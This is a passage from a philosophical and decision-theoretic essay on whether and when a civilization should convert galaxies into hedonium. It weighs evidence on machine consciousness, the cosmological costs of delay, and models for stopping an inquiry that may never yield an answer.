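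Butlin, Long and colleagues restated the method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), where they present the indicators as a way to inform estimates of how likely a particular system is to be conscious. The earlier report assumed computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness, but the newer article argues that the method can also accommodate other theories. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) goes further, adding theories on which consciousness depends partly on an organism's body, its surroundings or the material it is made of. It also notes that Campero compiled a separate set of indicators for pleasant and unpleasant experience in 2024. Those indicators are closer to what the designers of hedonium would need.

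The indicator method allows some progress without agreement on a theory. As Schwitzgebel says, anyone who gives the leading theories any credence should think that a system with every indicator is more likely to be conscious than a system with none. He also says that very small programs seem to meet the criteria of most theories, although hardly anyone would call those programs conscious. This problem would be acute for hedonium, because the pressure to get more pleasure per joule would push a designer toward the simplest possible version of each indicator. She might fill a galaxy with tiny programs that meet the criteria but feel nothing.

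Leaving indicators out is risky too. Schwitzgebel lists ten features that might be essential to consciousness, one of which is that experiences are available to memory, planning and speech. If that feature is essential, a mind without those faculties can't be conscious. He argues that neither introspection nor current science can establish which of the ten, if any, are essential.

### What a verdict from animals is worth

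Florentin Koch's *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* (2026) makes the most precise objection to indicator methods. Koch first asks how anyone could tell whether the resulting probabilities were any good. Forecasters are well calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days to which they give a 70 per cent chance of rain. Checking this requires a record of when it rained. There is no comparable record of which machines were conscious, so nobody can check a probability of machine consciousness this way.

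He points out that scientists derive the indicators mainly from biology. Even if an indicator tracked consciousness perfectly in humans and other animals, applying it to a machine would require a further assumption that it means the same thing there. Koch calls this a bridge assumption, and animal studies can't confirm it. A white paper by Susan Schneider and colleagues, summarized in Daily Nous' *AI Development and Consciousness*, makes the related point that the human case may be misleading.

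In the running example, suppose a test never errs in animals and has an even chance of working equally well on hedonium. If it doesn't work on hedonium, it is no better than a coin toss. The test is then right about hedonium 75 per cent of the time and is worth 0.075, the same as the investigation with that reliability. If the bridge assumption has only a 20 per cent chance of holding, the test is right 60 per cent of the time and, as before, is worth nothing. Repeating the test or improving its accuracy in animals would not help. These figures are illustrative, but they show how a learning ceiling could arise even while the science of animal consciousness continued to improve.

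Koch thinks researchers can partly test the bridge assumption. They could compare brains, lab-grown neural tissue, hybrids of neurons and electronics, brain-like chips and simulations based on a map of an actual brain, varying the material, the causal organization and the timing separately. If an indicator stopped agreeing with the others when only the material changed, that would be evidence against applying it to machines. Koch says agreement would show only that the indicator had passed a necessary test. That is true, but if failing the test would lower someone's confidence in the bridge assumption, passing it must raise that confidence at least a little. Research may therefore still make some progress before it reaches its limit, though nobody can say how much.

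### What experiments and surveys have shown

The largest direct contest between theories so far is the Cogitate Consortium's *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published in *Nature* in April 2025 after seven years of work. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene champions, we become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how much the parts of a physical system affect one another as a whole. Supporters of both theories and a neutral team agreed in advance on the experiments, each theory's predictions and how to interpret the results.

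For the consortium's article, Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues showed 256 people clearly visible images for varying lengths of time. They measured brain activity with functional MRI, with sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields and with electrodes inside the skull. If integrated information theory is right, areas at the back of the brain should stay in synchrony for as long as a person sees the image. The team did not find this synchrony, although activity there did reflect how long the image lasted. If workspace theory is right, a burst of activity should occur at the front of the brain when the image disappears, but this burst was mostly missing. The frontal areas also carried only some of the information about what people saw. The results supported some of each theory's predictions but challenged central claims of both.

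This is real progress on identifying which brain processes accompany experience, but not on the hard problem. Every participant was human and, presumably, conscious. The outcome could still have mattered for hedonium, because workspace theory allows for conscious software, while integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware. A clear win for either theory would have given people a reason to revise how likely they think conscious software is, subject to Koch's doubts about applying findings from brains to machines.

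The field doesn't seem close to agreement. PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories based on the biology of the brain, and Kuhn's broader 2024 count of more than 200. Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* recounts how the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet Chalmers in 1998 that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and lost. One lost bet is weak evidence about what people could learn in a thousand years, but a neural signature should be far easier to find than a solution to the hard problem.

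Schwitzgebel reports that in 2023 Chalmers gave a credence of about 25 per cent to conscious AI within a decade. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, the figures were 25 per cent within ten years and 70 per cent by 2100. These forecasts are about whether conscious machines will exist, and a respondent could be sure that they will while also thinking that nobody will ever be able to identify them. AI researchers are also not specialists in consciousness, and some AI could be conscious even if no design for hedonium would be.

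The Digital Consciousness Model, which Shiller and colleagues published in 2026, is more systematic. They combine experts' judgements about which indicators a system has with starting probabilities and with assumptions, taken from many theories, about how strongly each indicator counts. Koch accepts that the results may be a reasonable way to organize uncertainty, but denies that anyone can check them against the facts. A different choice of starting probabilities could give a different answer, and no observation so far would show which choice was better. (Whether someone could reasonably commit a galaxy on such a number, or without one, is a further matter.)

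### Avoiding suffering without settling consciousness

McClelland thinks people can be agnostic about consciousness and still decide how to act. What matters ethically is whether a system has good or bad experiences, and we may be able to say something about that without first deciding whether it is conscious. We can ask whether a machine has the kinds of states that would amount to suffering if it were conscious. If it has none, we needn't worry that it suffers, and if it has some, we can change the design or decline to build it.

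The method works because it only needs to show that a machine doesn't suffer, which is true both of a machine that feels nothing and of a conscious machine with no unpleasant states. With hedonium, the same reasoning shows only that the system would be enjoying itself if it were conscious. In the illustration with four conditions, being certain of that would raise her credence from about 0.41 to 0.51, but it would not reduce her doubt about whether the system is conscious.

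McClelland's approach could still make conversion less dangerous. Failed hedonium might suffer, and designers could reduce that risk by removing anything that would be painful if the system were conscious. Even then, a failure would be worth zero at best, as in the earlier table, and the alternative use would still be worth 0.5.

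## What is lost by waiting?

The breakthrough model used an invented figure for the loss from waiting, 0.01 per unit of time. Doubling it changed the result from a long search to no search. A civilization deciding about hedonium would need a realistic figure. Most people who have tried to estimate one were asking how urgently humanity should settle space, but their results also apply here.

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many lives are lost by delay in using the stars of the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. It assumes the supercluster has 10¹³ stars, each of which might power a computer performing 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, those computers could run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. Counting one life as a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹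 per second. Even without simulated minds, if ten billion biological people could live around each star, more than 10¹³ lives are lost per second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though these numbers seem to call for enormous haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a long delay uses up only a small part of the time available, whereas an existential risk threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently curtail its potential. He calculated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His comparison implies an annual loss rate, δ, of about one part in a billion or less (1 per cent divided by 10 million years).

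The fraction of value lost to delay is a better guide to how long to inquire than the total lost, because the benefit of choosing well and the loss from delay both grow with the size of the universe. Suppose the civilization could achieve a total value of *N*. A year's delay loses a fraction δ of that value, or δ*N*, and a year's inquiry that improves the expected result by a fraction *q* gains *qN*. The year is worthwhile if *q* is greater than δ, whether *N* is a thousand lives or 10⁵⁰. Losing trillions of lives per second would be a reason to hurry only if much less than that depended on choosing well.

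### The shrinking universe

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything we could send, even light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we can still affect a region with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, which contains about 20 billion galaxies. The radius shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion of its volume each year, which Ord gives as about one part in 5 billion. About three galaxies pass out of reach every year.

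| Delay | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 500 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | 4 in 5 |

The top row applies Ord's yearly rate, and the other rows restate his approximate percentages as fractions. The fractions change little whether ships travel at 2 or 100 per cent of the speed of light. Waiting the million years that MacAskill once suggested for the Long Reflection would put one galaxy in 5,000 out of reach. Ord points out that a year's delay would make up for the loss if it improved what the civilization did in each galaxy by one part in 5 billion. Finding out whether hedonium feels anything could bring a far larger improvement.

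Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, reached a similar figure using only the age of the universe. The universe is at least 10 billion years old, so we shouldn't expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its accessible value each year. Ord's rate is twice as high.

Stars also burn fuel during the delay. Ord notes that they turn less than 0.1 per cent of their mass into light, so a civilization that could extract energy from the rest would lose very little. It might do this by dropping matter into black holes, which releases 5.7 per cent of the mass as light. A civilization that could collect only starlight would lose more, around one part in 10 billion for each year of delay, because a star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years. Even when this is added to the loss of galaxies, δ stays below Bostrom's one part in a billion.

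These estimates could be badly wrong if cosmologists have misunderstood dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Ord assumes that its density stays constant. If it increased, the expansion might eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, leaving the civilization much less time than he supposes. If the expansion stopped accelerating, there would be no fixed limit on the number of galaxies within reach. Measurements fit his assumption to within about 10 per cent but don't yet exclude the alternatives.

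Another civilization might also reach the galaxies first. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, finds that almost any plausible sighting of one would mean some limit on our own expansion. Not seeing one is only limited reassurance because, as Ord explains, a civilization spreading at close to the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as we could see it. Nobody knows how to estimate the yearly risk of this, and it would be a loss only if the other civilization made worse use of the galaxies than we would have.

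### Is a colder universe worth waiting for?

Waiting might even increase what a given amount of matter could do. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) suggest in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations are dormant, saving their resources until the universe is colder. They call this aestivation, the term for sleeping through a hot season.

Their argument depends on Landauer's principle, that erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is a physical constant. A well-designed computer can avoid most erasures, but not the ones needed to correct errors. The radiation that fills space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In about 1.4 trillion years, it will reach a floor of around 10⁻³⁰ degrees. A joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as it can now. By this reckoning,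 the mass of the Earth used then could power more computation than the whole observable universe used now.

If hedonium ran on computers, each year of waiting would bring a gain instead of a loss. That gain would far outweigh the loss of distant galaxies, since Sandberg and colleagues calculate that using a single supercluster late would be worth more than using everything else within reach early. They add that the incentive to wait would end when the universe stopped cooling.

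Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that this assumes the waste heat has to go into the background radiation. They argue that erasure uses up negentropy, which measures how far a system is from having its energy spread out as evenly as possible. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error at any temperature.

A civilization with a hot object and a cold one can use the heat flowing between them to drive an engine that powers erasures, and put the resulting entropy into the cold object instead of into space. This works until the two objects reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased by then depends only on how far the objects were from equilibrium at the start, so a colder sky doesn't increase it. On this view, there is a reason to wait only after the civilization has taken control of all the matter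 it can reach and used up every temperature difference within it. Bennett and colleagues think the sky's falling temperature is a further reason to claim matter early, since even inert matter could be made into containers for trapping background radiation.

The present universe is full of objects at different temperatures, so the reply seems to refute the idea that using resources today wastes nearly all of them. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that their model is crude, and that a more realistic one might undermine both sides' conclusions. But they haven't shown that waiting loses much, since negentropy the civilization stores can be used to erase as many bits later as it could now. It seems safest to assume that a colder universe gives no bonus and to keep the annual loss rate based on Ord's figures.

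Even if the bonus is real, most of it might go to simulated minds, because computers might be able to run at extremely low temperatures and human bodies can't. Its value would then depend on whether such minds can be conscious.

### Which dangers make waiting costly?

The physical losses from waiting look trivial compared with even a small risk of catastrophe. In an illustration from an EA Forum entry on astronomical waste, failing to arrange the universe in the best way over the next decade might lose a billionth of the attainable value. A 0.1 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe in the same decade would lose a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

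It doesn't follow that a decade of inquiry costs a million times as much as the physical losses suggest. A danger is a cost of waiting only to the extent that committing would remove it. Let *h* be the chance of catastrophe in a year of inquiry, and let *k* be the chance in the same year if the civilization had already committed. When these chances are small,

δ ≈ *g* + (*h* − *k*),

where *g* is the physical loss. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 0.01 per cent. If *k* is also 0.01 per cent, the danger adds nothing to the cost of waiting. If committing would reduce the danger to 0.004 per cent, then it adds 0.006 per cent, about 300,000 times Ord's rate.

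The risk of a cosmic accident is no reason to stop inquiring if the accident would destroy hedonium as easily as it would destroy the inquirers. Irreversibly committing resources to hedonium might, however, prevent a war over what to do with the galaxy by removing what the two sides would fight about. It would also guard against loss of control, because the outcome could not be changed by a faction that tried to seize the resources or by later generations who wanted something worthless by present standards. But this would protect only the resources already committed, so converting one planet would do nothing for the rest of the galaxy.

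Living on one planet is dangerous too, but a civilization can reduce that danger without deciding about hedonium. Ord notes that independent settlements around many stars would make it far more robust, since it could survive the loss of individual settlements. If people can spread out while they keep inquiring, continued inquiry does not prolong the danger of being confined to one planet.

Committing could also create dangers, such as an accident while the civilization sets up the machinery for conversion. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that Bostrom calls a one-off danger of this kind a step risk and Ord calls it a transition risk. The civilization faces that danger no matter when it commits, but may reduce it by preparing for longer. If the danger is large enough, *k* can exceed *h*, and then delay lowers the risk.

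The formula leaves out the pleasure the hedonium would have produced during the year of waiting. This hardly matters if the hedonium would last for billions of years, but it matters more if the civilization is unlikely to survive for long. If the civilization had a one in a thousand chance of being destroyed each year, whatever it did, it could expect to last about a thousand years. Each year of delay would then reduce the total pleasure it could expect to produce by about a thousandth.

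Impatience would add to the loss from waiting in a similar way. If people cared 1 per cent less about pleasure for each year they had to wait for it, the yearly loss from impatience alone would be 50 million times Ord's rate. Bostrom notes that utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting for moral goods. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that an advanced civilization could pause its minds and experience the wait as an instant, but paused minds can't investigate anything.

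### What if there is nothing to lose?

By Bostrom's figures, our supercluster could hold 10¹⁵ times as many simulated minds as biological people, but nearly all of that extra value disappears if simulated minds feel nothing. The EA Forum's version of the calculation explicitly assumes that consciousness and the brain's other morally relevant properties depend on its functional organization. The largest estimates of what we lose by waiting therefore assume that simulated minds can be conscious, which is the question we would be waiting to settle.

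If the disputed theory is false, delaying conversion loses no benefit from conversion, but it may delay the alternative use. In the running example, suppose a year of inquiry would certainly reveal whether the theory is true. There is a 40 per cent chance that the delay reduces a payoff of 1 by a fraction δ and a 60 per cent chance that it reduces a payoff of 0.5 by the same fraction, so the expected loss is 0.4 × δ + 0.6 × 0.5 × δ, or 0.7δ. At Ord's rate, this is 0.00000000014, compared with a gain of 0.2 from knowing the answer.

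The loss from waiting also depends on population ethics, the study of how to value the creation of new people. Some philosophers think we have strong reasons to make existing people happy but no duty to create happy people. On such views, failing to create hedonium is no loss, because nobody exists who misses out on the pleasure. These views also remove most of the reason for conversion.

Person-affecting views can still make it urgent to avoid other kinds of delay. Bostrom considers a person-affecting version of utilitarianism, which is concerned with people who exist now or will exist anyway. Its supporters should want technology to advance quickly if some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit from the resources of space. He thought it would be overconfident to give the necessary breakthroughs less than about a 1 per cent chance. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*,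 Bostrom (2026) applies a person-affecting standard to advanced AI and finds that even high risks of catastrophe are often worth accepting. This urgency applies to medicine and other things that help existing people, but not to filling a galaxy with hedonium, which would not save anyone from old age. Work that helps existing people need not wait for a decision about whether to convert the galaxy.

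On other views, delay could even be a benefit. *For A Deep Reflection* contrasts totalism, which adds up everyone's welfare, with critical-level views, on which a life adds value only if its welfare exceeds some threshold and subtracts value if it falls short. Designers who wanted the most pleasure per joule might find that they could get it by creating enormous numbers of minds with faint pleasures rather than fewer minds with intense ones. A totalist might welcome the result, while someone with a critical-level view might think that every additional mind made things worse.

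### Using resources while the question is open

People can live good lives while they wait. Humanity now uses about 12 trillion watts of power, by Ord's figures, while the Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, over 30 trillion times as much. A civilization of today's size could debate for a million years without using a noticeable share of its resources.

A civilization could do much more than debate while it waits, as long as it left most of its matter fit for later conversion. Large populations could live around many stars on light that would otherwise be wasted. If their lives were worth 80 per cent as much as the best final use of that light, waiting would lose only a fifth of the light's potential value. Galaxies would still move out of reach at the same rate.

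A use that is physically reversible may be hard to reverse in other ways. If a trillion people had made their homes around a star, nobody could decently evict them to make room for hedonium. *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* argues more generally that delay can remove an option as well as reduce its benefits. A careful civilization might therefore leave most stars uninhabited to keep its choice open, even though some of their light would be wasted.

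In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, Robin Hanson argues that people could not prevent all practically irreversible change for many centuries in anything like our familiar world. He allows that they might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. Postponing conversion fits this exception better than the full Long Reflection does, because people could still make irreversible choices about almost everything else. But a delay of a million years would be hard to describe as limited.

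The civilization could also stop losing galaxies by sending out ships now and deciding later what to do with the places they reach. A reader commenting on *For A Deep Reflection* recommends this, arguing that moral reflection is good alongside expansion but should not delay it by much. In the aestivation plan, civilizations likewise claim matter first and use it later. Sandberg and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that a single solar system has enough resources to launch colonizing devices to nearly every solar system in a sizeable part of the visible universe.

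But expansion may be hard to reverse. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda, quoted by MichaelA, gives trying to spread to the stars as an example of a decision that might deserve a long reflection first. According to an EA Forum entry, critics of Ord's plan say that removing existential risk may require irreversible steps, including space settlement, so people might have to settle space before they have finished reflecting.

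People at home could keep deliberating about hedonium long after the ships leave, because a verdict only has to travel outward. Ships could return, and outposts could report back, only from within half the radius of the reachable region. About 2 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies are that close. A light signal sent a million years from now could still reach all but 0.02 per cent of the galaxies within reach today. If the ships travelled at 80 per cent of the speed of light, they could go only 80 per cent as far as a signal sent on the same day, so people at home could deliberate for more than 3 billion years before a verdict would come too late for the farthest outposts.

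Getting the outposts to obey may be much harder. Ord warns that values could drift so far over such periods that we might say new civilizations had replaced the original one. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) considers a civilization that harvests distant galaxies for its home, and concludes that this requires "tight coherence of value over cosmic time and distance". Leaving galaxies untouched until a verdict arrived from home would require the same coherence, and no one could correct an outpost that converted its own galaxy early.

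Sandberg and colleagues think that coordinating decisions made before launch might last, especially if they were partly self-enforcing. They also suggest that a civilization that can't renegotiate its plan once expansion is under way should keep it possible to act on rival theories of value. Designers could build ships that protected the matter they found and did nothing else with it until a signal came. But the designers would have to decide before launch who was entitled to send the signal, how the ships would recognize it, and what the ships should do if it never came.

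## When should inquiry stop if the answer may never come?

The people at home might never reach a verdict to send. Research could bring them closer to certainty and then stall, or it could continue for thousands of years without producing anything they could act on. The stall is easier to calculate, at least for someone who knows in advance how close to certainty research can bring her.

In the running example, her credence is 0.4, conversion is worth 1 or 0, and the alternative use is worth 0.5. Suppose all the research anyone could ever do would leave her credence at either 0.6 or 0.2, with an equal chance of each. The two figures must average 0.4, because if she expected her credence to rise, she would already have a reason to raise it. She would convert at 0.6, for an expected value of 0.6, and choose the alternative use at 0.2, for a value of 0.5. The average is 0.55, only 0.05 more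 than she can get by committing today, whereas a certain answer would add 0.2.

The learning ceiling also reduces the loss she should accept while she waits. If waiting destroys a fraction *L* of everything, a certain answer leaves her with 0.7 × (1 − *L*), which falls to today's 0.5 when *L* is about 29 per cent. With the ceiling, she would have 0.55 × (1 − *L*), which falls to 0.5 when *L* is about 9 per cent. If she loses one part in 10,000 each year, she could wait at most 3,400 years for a certain answer and 950 years for the limited one.

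Now suppose her credence after the research could only be 0.48 or 0.32. She might learn a great deal about consciousness, but she would choose the alternative use in either case. Since the research can't improve this choice, she should stop at once, even if she would lose almost nothing by waiting.

The direction in which research could move her credence also matters. Research that could never raise it above 0.5 has no value to her, even if it could refute the theory, because she already intends to take the alternative use. Someone who began at 0.6 would intend to convert, so she would gain only from research that might lower her credence below 0.5.

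### A question that may have no answer

In practice she won't know where the limit on understanding is, and people who are stuck can't easily tell whether they have reached a permanent limit or progress has only stalled for a century. Let *s*, the solvability of the question, be the probability that anyone could ever answer it. If the question is solvable, a conclusive answer arrives at a rate of λ per year; otherwise, none ever arrives.

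Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, use the same approach to model an entrepreneur whose first idea may be fundamentally flawed. While she works on the idea, a solution arrives at a rate λ if it is sound and never arrives if it is flawed. She becomes more pessimistic the longer she works without success.

Each year without an answer lowers the civilization's estimate of *s*, the probability that the question is solvable. A solvable question remains unanswered after *t* years with probability e^(−λ*t*), and an insoluble one remains unanswered with certainty. By Bayes' theorem, *t* years without an answer therefore multiply the odds of solvability by e^(−λ*t*). Suppose, for illustration, that *s* starts at 0.5 and that solvable questions of this kind take 1,000 years on average to answer, so that λ is 0.001. After 1,000 years without an answer, the odds have fallen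 from 1 to about 0.37, and *s* has fallen to about 0.27.

To decide whether to continue for another short time *dt*, she compares what she might gain with what she will lose. The chance of an answer in that time is λ*s* *dt*, and an answer would raise her expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.7. Waiting loses a fraction δ *dt* of the 0.5 she could have by committing now. She should therefore stop when

λ × *s* × (gain from an answer) = δ × (value of committing now).

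Looking only one moment ahead is safe here because solvability can only fall while there is no answer, so if the next moment isn't worth waiting for, no later moment will be. With a gain of 0.2 and a present value of 0.5, the condition becomes *s* = 2.5δ/λ. The table applies this condition to several annual loss rates.

| Annual loss rate (δ) | Solvability at which she stops | Longest inquiry | Chance of an answer by then | Expected value of the plan |
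|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.00025% | 12,900 years | 50% | 0.600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.5% | 3,700 years | 49% | 0.585 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 25% | 1,100 years | 33% | 0.522 |
| 2 in 10,000 or more | 50% or more | none | 0% | 0.500 |

When the loss rate is low, changing it has little effect on the length of the inquiry. Lowering it from one part in 100,000 a year to one in a billion reduces the loss from each year of waiting by a factor of 10,000, but lengthens the inquiry only three and a half times, to 12,900 years. Waiting that long at the lower rate loses about a thousandth of 1 per cent of the total value. She gives up then because the chance that the question has an answer has fallen to one in 400,000. Ord's figure for the loss of galaxies, one part in 5 billion a year, gives an inquiry of about 14,500 years.

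These results don't fit well with the largest figures for the Long Reflection. At a loss rate of one in a billion, a million years of unanswered inquiry makes sense only if a solvable question of this kind takes about 125,000 years on average to answer. Supporters could reply that the Long Reflection is meant to deal with many other questions too.

The table rests on several assumptions. She knows λ, which stays constant, and she initially thinks the question is as likely to be solvable as not. Any answer is certain and correct, and covers everything that *p* stands for, including how intense the pleasure is and how many subjects feel it. Until an answer arrives, she learns nothing about the theory, because there is no partial evidence and because the theory's truth affects neither the chance that the question is solvable nor how quickly it would be solved. The loss from waiting is the same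 fraction every year and affects both commitments equally. Research causes no other loss, and nobody's values change.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If the best available answer would only move her credence to 0.6 or 0.2, the gain is 0.05 instead of 0.2. The longest she should inquire then falls to 11,500 years at a loss rate of one in a billion and to 2,200 years at one in 100,000, and at one in 10,000 she should not begin.

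### What does silence show?

An answer is equally likely to arrive whether the theory is true or false, so her credence in it stays at 0.4 if no answer comes. She does, however, become more doubtful that the question can be answered. If people worked on the hard problem for a thousand years and failed, this would suggest that they can't solve it, not that computers can't feel. In Auster and colleagues' benchmark, her credence fell only because a proof could never arrive if the theory was false.

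When she gives up, she therefore takes whichever option looked better at the start. In the running example this is the alternative use, which was worth 0.5 before the inquiry, while conversion was worth 0.4. A failed inquiry doesn't change that comparison, so being unable to find the answer is no reason to convert. Someone who began with a credence of 0.6 would convert after giving up, because conversion looked better to them at the start. In both cases, the only effect of the failed inquiry is that less of the universe is left to use. At a loss rate of one in 10,000, there is a two in three chance that the inquiry fails and leaves her with about 0.45, when she could have had 0.5 at the outset.

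Silence leaves her credence unchanged only if true and false theories are equally easy to settle. Suppose people could confirm the theory with probability 0.65 if it were true, but refute it with probability only 0.4 if it were false. Solvability would still be 0.5, but endless silence would lower her credence from 0.4 to 0.28. If those probabilities were 0.35 and 0.6, solvability would again be 0.5, but endless silence would raise her credence to 0.52 and she would eventually convert.

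Both patterns are plausible. Consciousness might depend on a property of living brains that people can't understand, which would make the question insoluble and computed hedonium worthless. Silence would then count against the theory. On the other hand, it might be easier to show that a design feels nothing, since one missing ingredient could be enough, than to show that it feels something, which would require getting everything right. If false theories are easier to expose in this way, a theory that survives for thousands of years deserves some credit. Without a reason to prefer one of these explanations, she should probably treat silence as neutral. But a small shift, from 0.4 to 0.5, would reverse her decision, so she should look hard for such a reason before she commits.

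### How medical trials give up

When medical researchers end a trial because it is unlikely to succeed, they call it stopping for futility. In *A phase III randomized trial of gantenerumab in prodromal Alzheimer's disease*, Ostrowitzki, Lasser and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 797 people with very early Alzheimer's disease to a placebo or to one of two doses of gantenerumab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaques from the brain. They planned to check the results once half the patients had completed two years. An independent committee would recommend stopping if the chance of finding an effect of a specified size by the end was below 15 per cent. The estimate was 6 per cent, and the trial stopped.

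The committee's rule resembles the solvability condition because both depend on how likely further work is to succeed. If λ were 0.001 and waiting lost 6 parts in 100,000 a year, it would be right to give up when solvability fell to 15 per cent. She would reach that point after about 1,700 years. The loss figure comes from the earlier illustration, in which committing reduced the yearly chance of catastrophe from 0.01 to 0.004 per cent.

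A trial's failure is also some evidence against the drug, but perhaps only against the drug as the trial used it. In exploratory analyses, Ostrowitzki and colleagues found signs that higher doses of gantenerumab had more effect, and they suggested that the drug might need a higher dose to work. Researchers could test that in another trial. A civilization that has irreversibly committed its galaxies can't try again, so stopping wrongly would be a much worse mistake for it.

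Trials of another Alzheimer's drug, aducanumab, show how such a mistake can happen. *Is Aducanumab for LMICs?* reports that two identical trials stopped in March 2019 after a planned check found them futile. Later analysis found that, on the main measure, patients on the high dose had done better than those on the placebo in one trial, EMERGE, but slightly worse in the other, ENGAGE. *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease* explains that the futility calculation wrongly assumed that the drug's effect was similar in both trials and constant over time. The researchers had changed the dosing during the trials without revisiting those assumptions.

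The contradictory results make it hard to say whether stopping was a mistake, but the reasoning behind it was faulty. The solvability model has a similar weakness because it assumes that λ is constant. If researchers changed their methods after 500 years and she kept using the old rate to interpret the lack of an answer, she could stop much too early or too late.

*A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* found that 58 per cent of trials that stopped for futility had not formally set criteria for stopping in advance. In 12 per cent, the futility check was unplanned, and one monitoring board asked for it because the trial was having trouble with funding. People deciding about hedonium could likewise give up because they were bored or short of money, and call the question insoluble.

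### A bad approach or a hard question?

Failure may also mean that people have been approaching the question the wrong way. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, models someone who can pay to think of a new approach at any time and must divide her effort among the approaches she has. Each approach is either valid or flawed, and she can't tell which. The problem is either easy or hard, and a valid approach produces a solution more slowly if it is hard. The model allows the rate for hard problems to be zero, which would make them insoluble.

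Wu shows that when a researcher doesn't know how difficult a problem is, her best plan is to alternate between trying new approaches and going back to old ones. If she knew the difficulty, she would never return to an approach she had abandoned. Each failure with a new approach makes it more likely that the problem is hard. If it is hard, a valid approach could easily have produced nothing in the time she gave it, so the old approaches look better by comparison. She also works longer on the approaches she has before looking for another.

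For a civilization, this is a reason not to declare the question insoluble too soon. Suppose that if the question is solvable, each approach has a 20 per cent chance of eventually working. If the probability that it is solvable starts at 50 per cent, the complete failure of one approach lowers it only to 44 per cent. Five failures lower it to 25 per cent, and ten to 10 per cent, provided the approaches are independent. Fifty research programmes that all look for correlations between experience and activity in living brains might fail together for the reason McClelland gives, and would then count as closer to one failure than fifty.

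Carnehl and Schneider find that a deadline can be another reason to return to an abandoned idea. In their model, an entrepreneur with a deadline can either pursue her first idea or look for an alternative, which would take more time to turn into a solution. If she is optimistic about the first idea and has plenty of time, she starts with it and searches for an alternative when it doesn't work. Near the deadline she returns to the first idea because a new alternative would come too late to be of use, whereas without a deadline she would never return to it.

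People trying to settle the question of hedonium before a fixed date might do the same. They could test designs directly, then switch to looking for a deep explanation of consciousness, and return to testing designs when too little time remained to apply an explanation. Carnehl and Schneider add that more initial confidence in the first idea can lower the chance of success, because it delays the search for alternatives. A tighter deadline can sometimes help by prompting that search sooner.

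### Harder questions can deserve less time

*Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity* (Gonçalves, 2024) shows that it is often best to spend less time on harder questions. In its version of Wald's problem, evidence arrives continuously but with random noise, and a harder problem has more noise relative to the signal. As problems become harder, an optimal decision-maker always makes more mistakes, but the average time she spends first rises and then falls. She therefore decides quickly both when a problem is very easy and when it is very hard.

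Clearer evidence lets an inquirer reach any given level of confidence sooner, but it also makes it worthwhile to demand more confidence before deciding. The gain in speed matters more in easy problems, and the lower standard of confidence that suits unclear evidence matters more in very hard ones, so she may stop early in either case. Similarly, an exam candidate who hands in her paper early may have finished it or may have seen that she was getting nowhere.

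The result holds when there are two possible states and each moment of waiting lowers the payoff by the same amount. It also holds when later payoffs count for less. Most importantly, the decision-maker must know how hard the problem is before she starts and adjust her standard of confidence accordingly. In a revised version, Gonçalves (2026) makes explicit that harder problems take longer if the decision-maker keeps the same standard whatever the difficulty. Nobody deciding about hedonium can know the difficulty in advance, so the result applies only as far as they can estimate it.

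The solvability model has a similar pattern. The next table shows the longest inquiry for three speeds of research, with *s* kept at 0.5. The column headings give the average time a solvable question takes to answer.

| Annual loss rate | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1,500 years | 12,900 years | 106,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600 years | 3,700 years | 11,000 years |
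| 1 in 10,000 | 370 years | 1,100 years | none |
| 2 in 10,000 | 290 years | none | none |

When waiting loses very little, faster research shortens the inquiry, because an answer would come sooner and its absence sooner suggests that the question can't be solved. When waiting loses a lot, faster research can make inquiry worth starting. At a loss rate of one in 10,000, she shouldn't begin if a solvable question takes an average of 2,000 years or more to answer. The limit on inquiry is longest, at a little over 1,100 years, when the average is about 870 years, and it shortens as research speeds up further.

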